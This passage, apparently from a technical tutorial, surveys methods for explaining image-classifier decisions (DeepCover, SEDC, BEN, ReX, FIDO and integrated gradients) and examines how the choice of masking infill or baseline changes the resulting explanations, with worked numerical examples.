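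With VGG16 and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, nearly 40% of DeepCover's regions covered at most a tenth of the picture, about twice the share for extremal perturbation, the next best method. Another network, Xception, correctly labelled a picture "cowboy hat", but DeepCover's region showed the face under the hat, which suggests a shortcut worth testing.

A small region can be in the wrong place, so Sun and colleagues also pasted part of a red panda into 1,000 unrelated pictures, all of which two classifiers then labelled "red panda". A method succeeded if the overlap between its top-ranked pixels and the pasted part was at least half of their combined area. DeepCover succeeded in 76.7% of the pictures and extremal perturbation in 70.7%. When the required overlap was raised to 70%, which demands a more exact outline, DeepCover succeeded in only 9.8% and RISE in 25.7%.

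Masking the top-ranked 2% of pixels changed the label in 60% of the ImageNet pictures. DeepCover masks pixels independently, which RISE avoids because scattered changes can cause large swings in the score. Some of these label changes may therefore come from the speckled pattern rather than the loss of important content.

### SEDC: removing segments one at a time

Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, search for a necessary region instead. Their method, SEDC, divides the picture into segments (superpixels) and looks for a set E that meets two conditions:

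- removing E changes the label
- removing any smaller part of E leaves the label unchanged

They call such a set irreducible. It is not always the smallest in the picture, since an unrelated set elsewhere may have fewer segments.

SEDC starts by removing each segment alone. If no single removal changes the label, it takes the segment whose removal lowered the class score most and tries removing each other segment along with it. It keeps expanding the set with the largest drop so far until the label changes. In a photograph of a chihuahua, divided into 37 segments, SEDC replaced two segments near the nose with the picture's average colour, and the label became "French bulldog". This took at least 73 calls to the classifier, 37 for single segments and 36 for pairs.

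The dog picture shows how such a search can go wrong. Removing any one region leaves the score at 0.9, so the scores give no reason to expand one region over another. If the search happens to expand the head, it finds the head and body after five calls. If it expands the grass and then the grass with the head, it returns all three regions, although the grass is unnecessary. An optional last step tests every subset of the answer and would remove the grass. In a trial on 100 pictures of cats, this step found a smaller set in two cases, confirmed the original set in 96, and ran out of time in the other two.

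Vermeire and Martens also tested whether the highest-ranked segments from LIME and SHAP would change the label, taking as many segments as SEDC had needed. These segments changed it in 49% of cases for LIME and 62% for SHAP, so a tester who needs a set that changes the label cannot simply take the top of an attribution map. This doesn't make the rankings wrong, because neither method looks for such a set.

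A variant called SEDC-T keeps removing regions until the classifier gives a label chosen in advance. Testers can use it on a misclassified picture to find which regions must be removed before the correct label appears. Vermeire and Martens tried it on 2,121 misclassified pictures and reached the correct label in 86% of them within 15 seconds. In a picture of a beacon that the network had labelled "missile", the removed region was a patch of cloud resembling an exhaust plume. Many of the unsuccessful searches involved pictures in which the "wrong" label was also true, such as a desk with a computer mouse on it.

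### BEN: combinatorial testing

SEDC has difficulty detecting segments that matter only together. Combinatorial testing is designed for such cases. Testers assume that most failures depend on a few settings at once, so they choose a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two settings (a two-way test set) or any three. In *Combinatorial Methods for Explainable AI*, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2020) proposed using its fault-location methods to explain AI decisions. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to images using BEN, an existing debugging tool.

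Each segment is a setting with two values, masked or kept. For the three regions of the dog picture, four tests cover every pair of values:

| Test | Head | Body | Grass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kept | kept | kept | pass |
| 2 | kept | masked | masked | pass |
| 3 | masked | kept | masked | pass |
| 4 | masked | masked | kept | fail |

Three pairs of values occur only in the failing test: head and body masked, head masked with grass kept, and body masked with grass kept. BEN marks such pairs as suspicious and generates more tests to separate them. The tests that mask only the head and only the body both pass, which rules out the second and third pairs. After six tests, only the correct pair, head and body masked, is left. Occlusion gave every region of this picture a score of 0.

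The saving grows with the number of segments. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' example, a picture has 20 segments and therefore over a million possible masks, but 12 tests cover all pairs. Four tests passed and eight failed. After a few more rounds, BEN reported that masking segments 10 and 12 while keeping segment 17 was a failure-inducing combination, meaning that every test containing it should fail. Masking only segments 10 and 12 changed the label, so these two segments were the explanation.

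Some combinations that BEN reports are useless. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the example of a combination that keeps both segments 1 and 4. It includes no segment to remove, and it cannot cause the label to change, since the original picture also keeps both segments and has the original label. Such coincidences can occur with only twelve tests.

The full experiment used VGG16, 50 random ImageNet pictures with up to about 25 segments each, and black infill. The method found a region whose removal changed the label in 44 pictures, with 20 to 25 tests per picture on average. In 24 of the 44, masking the segments BEN had named, at most three per picture, was enough to change the label. In the other 20, the label changed only after the researchers masked one to five more segments from a failed test, so BEN's combination was not failure-inducing in the strict sense.

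### Could the black infill explain BEN's results?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not repeat their masks with another colour, so the fill colour could in principle have contributed to any of the 44 label changes.

In one picture, blackening a single segment changed the label from "white stork" to "black stork". The black infill may well have supplied evidence for the new label. This was one of the 24 pictures in which BEN's combination worked directly, so even the clearest results could be affected in this way.

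The example with 20 segments also leaves some failures unexplained. If each test masks about half of the segments, segments 10 and 12 are both black in roughly three of the 12 tests. Eight tests failed, so about five failures must have had another cause. Other important segments may have been missing, or the large black area may itself have caused the network to misclassify the picture. The four passing tests are some evidence against the black area being the cause, since they probably contained about as much black. For at least two of the 50 pictures, however, every initial test failed, so there were no passing tests to compare with.

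The 20 pictures that needed extra masking are also less certain, because the extra segments added black as well as removing content. The published figures are therefore consistent with any number from about one (the stork) to 44. For each picture, refilling the same segments with a different colour and blackening an equal number of segments elsewhere would narrow the range. Vermeire and Martens did the first kind of check on their chihuahua, and the nose remained part of the answer when they used blur or random pixels instead of the average colour.

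### ReX: splitting the picture where it matters

SEDC and BEN can only return whole segments. ReX, the successor to DeepCover, needs no segmentation and can narrow a region down to a few pixels. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes ReX in full.

Chockler and colleagues treat the mask as a causal model. Each pixel's mask value is a variable, and a single output variable is 1 if the classifier gives the original label and 0 otherwise. Setting a pixel's variable is an intervention, and the output shows its effect. They assume that the pixel variables are independent. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, but the researchers defend the assumption on the grounds that covering one pixel never alters the others.

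In this model, an explanation is a minimal sufficient region. If a fully masked picture already gets the original label, the only explanation is the empty set. Checking whether a given set is an explanation is co-NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known or expected. ReX therefore approximates explanations.

ReX uses responsibility to decide where to look. The responsibility of a pixel is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation does. If we count regions instead of pixels, the dog's head and body each have a responsibility of 1 because either is enough alone, and the grass has 0. If the classifier needed both the head and the body, each would have 1/2.

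An earlier version of the method, in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021), defined responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other pixels that must be masked before masking this one changes the label. This gives the head 1/2 when either part is enough and 1 when both are needed, the reverse of the new values. The pseudocode in the 2026 paper still uses the old formula, but the paper's definition and examples use 1/k, so anyone who reimplements the method should follow the definition.

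The algorithm has two stages. The first builds a map of responsibility:

1. Cut the picture at random into four rectangles.
2. Test the combinations of visible rectangles. There are 15 with at least one visible, but the one with all four is the original picture, so 14 tests are enough.
3. Give each rectangle a responsibility of 1/k, where k is the number of rectangles in the smallest passing combination that contains it.
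4. Cut the rectangles of a passing combination into four again and repeat. If a combination needs two rectangles, keep one fully visible while splitting the other, then swap.
5. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same responsibility.
6. Start again with a new random cut, 20 times by default, and average the results.

By default, ReX follows only the smallest passing combination at each level. If that were always one quarter of the previous area, a 224 by 224 pixel picture would take seven levels, or about 100 tests for each starting cut and 2,000 in total. Trying several starting cuts is important because a poor cut can make the deciding region hard to find. If the region lies in the centre, for example, all four rectangles may look equally important.

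In the second stage, ReX uses the same greedy extraction as DeepCover. It adds pixels to a fully masked picture in order of responsibility and stops when the original label returns.

For a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle, one starting cut produced a crude map. With more cuts, the map showed separate peaks on either side of the person, and after 100 cuts the strongest peak was at the rear tyre. A ResNet50 predicted "bus" from the rear tyre alone, but from the front tyre only when a small piece of the rear one was included.

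Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other tools by applying the same greedy extraction to each tool's ranking. On ImageNet pictures, the average sufficient region covered the following percentages of the picture:

| Source of the ranking | ResNet50 | ViT-B/32 (transformer) | ConvNeXt-Large (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 |
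| Kernel SHAP | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

All the tools ran with their default settings, so the poor figures for Kernel SHAP may be due to too few samples rather than a weakness of Shapley values. In a separate test, the researchers added black patches to pictures without changing the label. A good explanation should contain very little of such a patch, because the patch contributes nothing to the label. With a ResNet50, about 97% of the average ReX region lay outside the patch, compared with 85 to 92% for the other tools.

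### Sufficient, necessary and complete regions

ReX finds sufficient regions. Kelly and Chockler extend the same causal model to necessary regions and to complete regions, which are both sufficient and necessary. Each definition also requires that no smaller part of the region meets the same condition. In the dog picture, the only complete region is the head and body together.

The definitions can include a confidence threshold δ. A region is δ-sufficient if the masked picture keeps at least δ times the original confidence. A complete region is 1-complete if it reproduces the original confidence exactly, and the extra pixels it needs to do so are called adjustment pixels. In the washbasin photograph, a tiny sufficient region had a confidence of only 0.04, while a complete region reached 0.757, higher than the whole picture's 0.6. Bringing the confidence back down to 0.6 took 82% of the picture,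 so much of the photograph slightly weakened the prediction.

Removing a complete region also shows how the classifier labels the rest of the image. It labeled the washbasin a "toilet seat" without its complete region, and a colobus monkey a "guenon", another monkey, without its muzzle. The new label helps a tester because it suggests which distinction the region supports.

### Why non-monotonic behaviour matters for tests

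In the ladybug photograph, adding a few more original pixels to a sufficient region changed the classifier's label to "eft". This is a practical problem for anyone who builds tests from regions. Kelly and Chockler give the number of added pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another, both far below 1% of a typical input picture.

Testers often tidy up a region before using it, for example by drawing a box around it, smoothing its outline or adding a margin, so that a person can recognise the content. Because real classifiers are not monotonic, a tidied region that shows more of the original picture may fail even though the exact region passed. A tester could then report a fault that depends on the width of the margin. The flip from ladybug to newt also occurred in a picture that was almost entirely infill, so it does not show that the network confuses the two animals in ordinary photographs.

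Checking an answer also takes more tests when the classifier is non-monotonic. Suppose SEDC returns 16 segments. With a monotonic classifier, 16 tests would be enough, each putting back one segment to see whether the label returns. But a real classifier might still change its label when some smaller group is masked, so every smaller group has to be tested. For one cat picture with 16 segments, that meant 65,518 subsets, and the check ran out of time. BEN has a related problem. Every test containing its failure-inducing combination should fail, but masking something else as well can restore the label, and a few dozen tests cannot rule this out.

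A sufficient region and a necessary region might not overlap, so a tester who has found a sufficient region still has to test whether covering it changes the label.

As a precaution, a tester can uncover the rest of the picture gradually, in perhaps ten steps, and record the label at each step, repeating this in several random orders. Kelly and Chockler consider a stricter condition, that the label must stay the same whichever additional pixels are uncovered. There are far too many combinations to test them all, but even a sample would reveal a region as fragile as the ladybug's. A region that keeps its label at nearly every step is a much better basis for a test case.

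### Region sizes in 15 models

If some networks need much smaller regions than others, region size might help in choosing between them. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to compare 15 models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with the same settings and random seed throughout. The models came from five families with three models each. Accuracy is for the 500 pictures with known labels:

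| Family | Average sufficient region (% of picture) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 (convolutional) | 5.0 to 8.1 | 88.0 to 89.4 |
| EVA (transformer) | 5.4 to 7.0 | 89.0 to 89.4 |
| ViT (transformer) | 9.9 to 15.6 | 87.2 to 90.0 |
| ResNet152 (convolutional) | 13.4 to 14.4 | 82.8 to 84.2 |
| Inception (convolutional) | 23.0 to 25.0 | 80.0 to 84.0 |

The regions also lay in different places. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that share no pixels. The average between the best models of each family was only 0.14 to 0.30. Differences in size explain part of this. Regions covering 5.4% and 23% of a picture, the sizes for EVA Giant and Inception V4, have a Dice coefficient of at most 0.38, even if the smaller lies entirely inside the larger. The measured value for these two models was 0.14, so their regions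 differed in location as well as size. A test region found with one model should therefore not be reused for another without checking.

Regions were larger for wrong predictions in all 15 models. After allowing for differences between the models, the average increase was about 2.6 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues suggest using region size as an extra check on individual predictions, but add that its practical value may be limited. The increase is small compared with the differences between models, which reach 20 points, so a single large region is weak evidence of an error.

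### Reliance or tolerance of the masking value

These figures depend on how well each model classifies mostly covered pictures, as well as on how much of a picture it relies on. A region can be as small as 5% of the picture only if the model still gives the right label when a constant value covers the other 95%. A model that classifies such pictures poorly will need a larger region, even if it relies on the same details in ordinary photographs.

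Kelly and colleagues used a masking value of 0, applied after the usual preprocessing, so it was not necessarily black. They note that nearly every picture ReX tested was out-of-distribution, and they describe region size as a good indicator of how robust a model is to such pictures. They also suggest that very small regions may indicate overfitting, and they call the large models "myopic". A small region could therefore be a sign of either robustness or overfitting, and its size alone cannot show which.

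Other evidence suggests that tolerance of gaps considerably affects region size. The two families with the smallest regions, EVA and ConvNeXt-V2, were both pre-trained to predict hidden parts of images, which may have helped them handle gaps. Accuracy does not explain the differences, because ViT Huge V1 and one of the ConvNeXt-V2 models were almost equally accurate (88.2% and 89.0%), yet their regions covered 15.6% and 5.0% of the image.

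The results of Chockler and colleagues also suggest that the share of the picture a network needs is not a fixed property of its design. In their experiments, a ResNet50 needed 3.3% of the picture and a transformer 16.9%. In the 15-model comparison, the deeper ResNet152 models needed about 14% and the best transformers under 7%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different pictures and different trained versions of the networks, but it suggests that how a network was trained can matter more than whether it is convolutional or a transformer.

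The comparison between right and wrong predictions is less vulnerable to this problem because the model and the masking value stay the same. But wrong predictions often have low confidence, and masking most of the image can easily change a label that has only a narrow lead. The larger regions for wrong predictions may therefore show only that the model was less certain.

Repeating the search with several masking values would test this directly. If a model's regions grow from 5% to 15% of the picture when grey replaces 0, or if the models' ranking changes, the original sizes mostly reflected tolerance of masking with 0. A check that needs less computation is to keep random regions of the same size and shape. If a model keeps its label nearly as often with a random 5% of the picture as with the region ReX chose, the small size is little evidence of what that region contains.

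## Choosing a fixed infill such as black, average colour, blur or noise

A fixed infill replaces the removed region using a simple rule rather than a generative model. The usual choices are black, grey, blur and noise, and each is a guess about what a picture looks like where it carries no information. Kelly and colleagues used one such infill, a single masking value, for all 15 models.

### One pixel, three baselines

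Take a classifier whose score is 2x, where x is the brightness of a single pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In the picture under study the pixel has a brightness of 0.1. Replacing it with a baseline value b changes the score from 2x to 2b, so the pixel's contribution is 2(x − b):

| Baseline value b | Contribution of the pixel |
|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0.2 |
| 0.5 (grey) | −0.8 |
| 1 (white) | −1.8 |

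A tester who replaces the pixel with black would report weak evidence for the class, and one who replaces it with white would report strong evidence against it. Neither is mistaken, because they compared the pixel with different colours.

A pixel that equals the baseline always gets a score of zero, however large its weight. Covering a black object with black leaves the picture unchanged, so occlusion gives the object a score of zero even if the classifier depends on it entirely. A search for a sufficient region can also miss the object, because it remains in the picture when everything outside the region is blacked out. The search can then return only whatever else the classifier needs.

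*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example of the same problem. A model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a recorded level of 0. With a baseline of 0, blood sugar gets no importance, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

### What zero means after normalisation

Software usually normalises a picture before the network receives it, by subtracting each colour channel's average over the training pictures and dividing by its standard deviation. Many ImageNet classifiers use averages of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue, and standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A black pixel then becomes about −2.1, −2.0 and −1.8. A pixel with zero in every channel after normalisation is the average colour, a slightly warm mid-grey.

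For these classifiers, "zero" and "dataset mean" are the same infill if the program masks after normalisation, but different infills if it masks before. Other systems only rescale the pixel values, so zero is mid-grey if the new range is −1 to 1 and black if it is 0 to 1. Two studies that both report a masking value of 0 may therefore have used different colours. A tester can find out which colour a program uses by reversing the normalisation on one masked picture and looking at it.

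### What each infill assumes

*Back to the Baseline* compared 11 fixed infills, including several that its researchers devised. The table covers the main kinds and adds blur and another photograph, which were not among the 11.

| Infill | Assumption about "no information" | What stays visible | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Darkness is empty | The outline of the region, and anything black in it | Hard edges and large dark shapes |
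| Dataset mean | The average training colour favours no class | The outline, and anything of that grey | Hard edges, usually with less contrast |
| Average colour of the picture | The overall colour of this picture is neutral | The outline and the overall colour, such as the green of a lawn | Milder edges |
| Random flat colour | No colour is neutral, so chance should decide | The outline | Hard edges and sometimes vivid colours, which change between runs |
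| Noise | Every pixel could have any value, whatever its neighbours are | The outline | A fine grain that photographs rarely have |
| Blur | Only fine detail is informative | Large shapes and colours | Few edges, but an out-of-focus patch |
| Shuffled pixels | Only the arrangement is informative | The colours | Grain, and scattered specks of colour |
| Another photograph | A typical picture holds no evidence for this class | The outline | Real objects and textures, with seams around them |

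The contrast at the edge of a flat-colour patch depends on the surrounding pixels. On a 0-to-1 scale, a black patch can differ from a neighbouring pixel by as much as 1, whereas a mid-grey patch can differ by at most 0.5. This favours grey over black in ordinary photographs, but a grey patch still has the outline of the mask, so if the mask follows a dog's silhouette exactly, the patch is shaped like a dog.

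"Noise" can mean replacing a pixel with a random value, which destroys the original, or adding a random value to it, which leaves the original partly visible. For a linear score with zero as the infill, a pixel's effect is its weight times its value. With added noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the average effect is half the weight, whatever the pixel's value. *Back to the Baseline* uses these two cases to argue that an infill can favour one attribution method over another even when the classifier is simple.

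Blurring barely changes a pixel in a plain area, because its neighbours have nearly the same value. If our pixel of 0.1 lies in an even patch of 0.1, its contribution is zero, like that of a black pixel on a black baseline. If its neighbourhood averages 0.4, the contribution is 2(0.1 − 0.4) = −0.6. Blur therefore favours edges and texture over smooth surfaces such as sky or a painted door. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what many ImageNet pictures showed even when the whole picture was blurred. Their ResNet had less missingness bias with blur than with flat colours, but this may be partly because blur removes so little. The dataset mean, a random colour for each picture and a random colour for each pixel gave much the same results as black.

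*Back to the Baseline* describes a general trade-off between removing content and keeping the image similar to those the network was trained on. It measures removal by how far the logits fall, and unfamiliarity by the distance between the network's internal features for the masked image and those for the nearest training image. The infills that removed the most content also moved images furthest from the training data.

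One proposal is a fixed infill made for a particular network. A computer adjusts an image until the values entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, while keeping the average mix of coarse and fine detail found in the dataset. The result offered a better compromise than the standard infills. The images looked very different for the nine networks tested, so an infill that is empty for one network may not be empty for another. However, the procedure makes the image empty as a whole, so a piece of it next to real pixels may still form an edge or a shape that the network responds to.

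### Integrated gradients

In some methods the baseline is easy to overlook, because it sits in the default settings of a program. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, requires the user to supply one. The method blends gradually from a baseline picture r to the original x, and adds up the gradients on the way. The score of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

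where s is the class score and α runs from 0 (only the baseline) to 1 (only the original). In practice a program replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of blends. Sarpong and Commey give 20 to 300 as typical, and Sturmfels and colleagues used 500. For the one-pixel classifier the gradient is 2 at every blend, so the formula gives 2(x − b), the same as before.

The gradient at the original picture alone would not be enough, because a network's score often levels off once the evidence is strong. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the score 1 − e^(−5x) for a single feature x with the value 1. The gradient there is only 0.034, so the feature seems to hardly matter. But lowering x to 0 would reduce the score by 0.993, which is exactly the attribution that integrated gradients gives the feature.

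Like Shapley values, the scores are complete, meaning they add up to s(x) − s(r). If the sum is far from this difference, the program needs more blends. This check doesn't show whether the baseline was a good choice, because completeness holds for every baseline.

The credit each feature gets for a prediction can change considerably with the baseline. In another of Sarpong and Commey's examples, the score is x₁ × x₂, both features equal 1, and two different attributions are each correct for the baseline used. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second feature differs between the baseline and the picture.

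### How strongly the baseline affects the map

Sturmfels and colleagues applied integrated gradients to Inception V4 with various baselines. With a black baseline, the map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the animal, and choosing another constant colour only changed which parts were missing. They note that the method's inventors knew of this property and considered it part of what a baseline means, since an absent feature should get no credit. That defence works if black means "absent", but black is part of a killer whale's colouring.

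Replacing every pixel with the valid value furthest from its own, so that 0.1 becomes 1 and 0.9 becomes 0, ensures that no pixel equals its baseline. But the result resembles a high-contrast negative, from which a person could often recognise the original, so it is a poor model of missing information.

Sturmfels and colleagues also tested the maps on 1,000 correctly classified pictures by removing the highest-ranked pixels and recording how fast the score fell. Baselines of uniform noise and of training pictures did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so this kind of test may favour maps made with the same infill it uses. When they removed a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than a random map. They drew no conclusion about which baseline is best. Sarpong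 and Commey credit them with finding that black and average baselines disagree about the sign of most features, but the article by Sturmfels and colleagues reports no such measurement. The linear example shows that such reversals can happen, but it doesn't show how common they are.

In a larger comparison, Jain and colleagues used LIME to explain a ResNet-50's predictions on 10,000 pictures with eight infill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. They compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours and found that the explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. These colours are extreme (black, white and six vivid ones), so explanations made with two shades of grey would probably agree better. But black is a common default, and many users would find white just as reasonable.

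### Averaging over several baselines

If no single baseline is neutral, a tester can average the results over many. Expected gradients does this for integrated gradients by drawing baselines at random, usually from the training pictures. Sturmfels and colleagues argue that this is a more natural way to represent a missing pixel than a constant, because a person who doesn't know the pixel's value assumes that it is like those in other pictures.

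Averaging over baselines helps when a classifier responds to a particular shade. Suppose the score is 1 − 4(x − 0.5)², which is highest for mid-grey, and the pixel is mid-grey. Its contribution is 0 with a mid-grey baseline, but one third when averaged over baselines spread evenly from 0 to 1. For a linear score, averaging gives the same result as using the average baseline. The average of 2(x − b) over many values of b is 2(x − the average b), so with the same evenly spread baselines the pixel of 0.1 gets −0.8, as it does with mid-grey, and a pixel equal to the average baseline still gets 0.

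The amount of computation depends on how one averages over infills. Running integrated gradients in full for each of 20 baselines, with 50 blends each, takes 1,000 gradient calculations instead of the 50 needed for one baseline. Expected gradients avoids this by drawing a new baseline and a new α for each calculation. With 500 draws it takes as much computation as integrated gradients with 500 blends, but its scores converge more slowly because both the baseline and α vary at random. Mask-based methods have no such shortcut if every mask is tried with every infill, so 1,000 LIME masks with five infills take 5,000 calls to the classifier.

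Training pictures also add content of their own. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) criticises expected gradients for often overrating irrelevant background. Averaging also hides disagreement between infills. If a region scores 0.3 with one infill and −0.3 with another, the mean of 0 suggests that the region is irrelevant, even though its effect depends on what replaces it. Averaging is therefore safest when the tester also keeps the separate results.

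### Medical scans

On many medical scans, the empty space around the body is black, so a black patch inside the brain looks like a hole. Old strokes also often appear dark on the type of MRI scan in the next example, so a dark infill may resemble the damage that the tester wants to remove.

Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *3D ReX*, extended ReX to three-dimensional scans and tried three infills on a network that detects strokes. The network had an accuracy of 97% on 124 test scans. The results differed sharply:

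- Zero gave regions that largely overlapped the lesion, the area damaged by the stroke.
- Patches from a healthy person's scan gave regions elsewhere in the brain.
- The mean intensity across stroke patients gave no interpretable result.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues stress that they apply the zero after preprocessing, so it is not necessarily black, and they describe it as a value unlikely to match any physical part of the brain. They also report scaling the scans to a range of 0 to 1. If scaling was the last preprocessing step, zero was the darkest possible value, the same as the space outside the brain. They don't explain why the mean failed. The network may label a scan filled entirely with the mean as "stroke", in which case the empty region is already sufficient for that label.

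A map that matches human expectations can still misrepresent the network, so the fact that zero highlighted the lesion is not enough reason to trust it. Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrate this with pictures of handwritten digits in which the brightness of one corner revealed the answer. A simple edge detector traced the digits, while expected gradients highlighted the corner. Removing the corner confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

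The healthy patches might have exposed something similar. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that the network draws on a complex set of brain regions. A simpler possibility is that it may have learned differences between scanners or image preparation methods, since all the stroke patients came from one collection of scans and all the healthy people from another. A patch from a healthy scan would then replace traces of the first collection with traces of the second. Using patches from healthy people scanned on the same machines as the patients would help to separate the two explanations. Navaratnarajah and colleagues describe their test as small, without a numerical evaluation across a large dataset, so it cannot show which infill is right for brain scans.

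Two groups, in 2019 and 2020, judged constant values, noise and blur unsuitable for medical images. One instead used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, and the other used an inpainter, which generates content to fit the surroundings. However, a 2024 study of brain tumours used ReX with an infill value of 0, and the resulting regions coincided well with outlines drawn by people.

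### A procedure for choosing

No infill suits every picture, so the choice has to start from the picture and the region under test.

1. List candidates of different kinds, such as a flat colour, a blur and a few unrelated photographs. Black and white are both flat colours and leave the same outline, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between grey and a photograph. Reverse the normalisation to see what each one looks like.
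2. Rule out those that the image already contains. For a colour, measure how much of the region lies close to it. For a blur, compare the region with its blurred copy. For a photograph, make sure that it doesn't show the class in question. Also run the classifier on each infill alone, and drop any that already gets the label under study.
3. Run at least two of the remaining infills with the same masks, regions and random seeds, so that nothing else differs.
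4. Report the score of each region under each infill, and mark the regions whose sign, rank or effect on the label changes.

Kelly and Chockler's stronger definition of a sufficient region makes the third step stricter by requiring the label to hold under every infill in a chosen set, which can include other pictures. They see no natural equivalent for necessary regions, so it is better to report those separately for each infill.

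Suppose the dog from the first example is black and its owner wears a plain grey coat. Black is a poor infill for the dog, and mid-grey and blur are poor infills for the owner, because they leave the region looking much the same. If covering the owner with part of another photograph lowers the score for "dog" by 0.3, and blurring the owner lowers it by only 0.02, the tester should report both figures. The blur may have left the coat visible, or the photograph may have introduced something that counts against "dog". Repeating the test with five other photographs would help to show which explanation is right. A drop of about 0.3 each time would suggest that removing the owner lowers the score, while a drop with only one photograph would suggest that the photograph itself lowers it.

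## Infilling with generated content

A piece of another photograph has realistic textures, but it rarely fits the picture around it. An inpainter generates content from the pixels that remain, so the result can match the nearby lighting, textures and objects. This comes closer to the definition of removal by Chang and colleagues, an average over plausible fills. Write K for the kept pixels and c for one possible content of the gap. The score after removal is then

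F(K) = Σ p(c | K) × f(K, c)

where p(c | K) is the probability of content c given the kept pixels, f(K, c) is the classifier's score for the completed picture, and the sum runs over all possible contents. Nobody can list them all, so in practice a program draws a few from a generative model.

In the photograph of the dog and its owner, suppose 70% of the plausible fills for the owner's region show a person. If "dog" scores 0.9 with a person there and 0.6 without one, F is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. Removing the owner then lowers the score by only 0.09, compared with 0.3 for black infill with the same classifier.

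### Prediction difference analysis

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, applied this definition to small patches. They extended a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko that removed one feature at a time and drew its replacement without regard to the other features. For images, the procedure is:

1. Take a patch of 10 by 10 pixels inside a window of 14 by 14.
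2. Draw ten replacements for the patch from a multivariate normal distribution, given the surrounding pixels in the window.
3. Average the classifier's probability for the class over the ten completed pictures.
4. Compare the odds before and after removal, then move the patch by one pixel.

The comparison uses the weight of evidence,

WE = log₂ odds(before) − log₂ odds(after)

where the odds are p/(1 − p). A value of 1 means that removal halves the odds. For the dog's owner, the odds fall from 9 to about 4.3, which gives 1.1. Each pixel's final score is the average over all the patches that contain it, and a negative score marks evidence against the class. In a picture of a cockatoo, the face supported the label and parts of the body counted against it, probably because the network took them as evidence for "white wolf", its second choice.

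A picture 224 pixels wide has 215² = 46,225 patch positions, so filling each one ten times requires over 460,000 predictions. In 2017, computing one map took 20 minutes with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and 70 minutes with VGG16.

Zintgraf and colleagues also made maps with marginal sampling, which fills the patch with pixels from the same place in other pictures. The conditional maps concentrated more on the object. In a picture of a saxophone, marginal sampling gave high scores to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. Conditional sampling gives such pixels lower scores, because a pixel scores high only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. A low score can therefore mean that the classifier ignores a patch, or only that the patch is easy to predict from its surroundings.

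### FIDO

Prediction difference analysis removes one patch at a time, so, like occlusion, it can miss evidence that occurs in two places. FIDO searches for a whole region, which may have separate parts. It uses the two losses of Fong and Vedaldi, with a penalty λ for each pixel removed (deletion) or kept (preservation), but it uses log-odds as the score and averages each loss over many random masks. In the published formulas, the two size penalties are swapped if 1 in the mask means "kept". This is probably a slip, since minimising the published deletion loss would remove the whole picture.

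The losses contain averages because FIDO adjusts probabilities instead of a single mask. Each pixel has its own dropout rate, the probability that a random mask removes it. The search runs as follows:

1. Set every dropout rate to 0.5, on a grid of 56 by 56 values that the program enlarges to the size of the picture.
2. Draw a batch of masks, deciding separately for each pixel whether to keep it.
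3. Fill the removed pixels of each masked picture with a sample from the inpainter.
4. Score the completed pictures and adjust the dropout rates to lower the loss.
5. Repeat for 300 batches. The final rates form the attribution map.

Sampling masks of zeros and ones suits an inpainter, which requires an exact choice of pixels to replace. Fong and Vedaldi's mask can remove a pixel partially, for example by 40%. When Chang and colleagues added an inpainter to that older method, they had to choose a cut-off above which a pixel counted as removed, and the maps changed sharply with the choice.

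A yes-or-no decision has no gradient, so during the search FIDO uses a smooth approximation called the Concrete distribution. Its temperature of 0.1 keeps most values close to 0 or 1. The search uses the Adam optimiser with a learning rate that falls linearly from 0.05, a smoothness penalty of 0.01 and a λ of 0.001. At that λ, keeping another 1,000 pixels improves the objective only if it raises the log-odds by more than 1. One map took about a minute on a single graphics processor. Batches of fewer than four masks gave poor results.

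Chang and colleagues compared three fixed infills with three that depend on the kept pixels. The strongest of the latter was CA-GAN, a generative adversarial network. One part of the network learns to fill gaps while another learns to distinguish those fills from real content. On 1,971 ImageNet pictures, maps made with CA-GAN had the smallest share of their selected pixels outside the hand-drawn box around the object.

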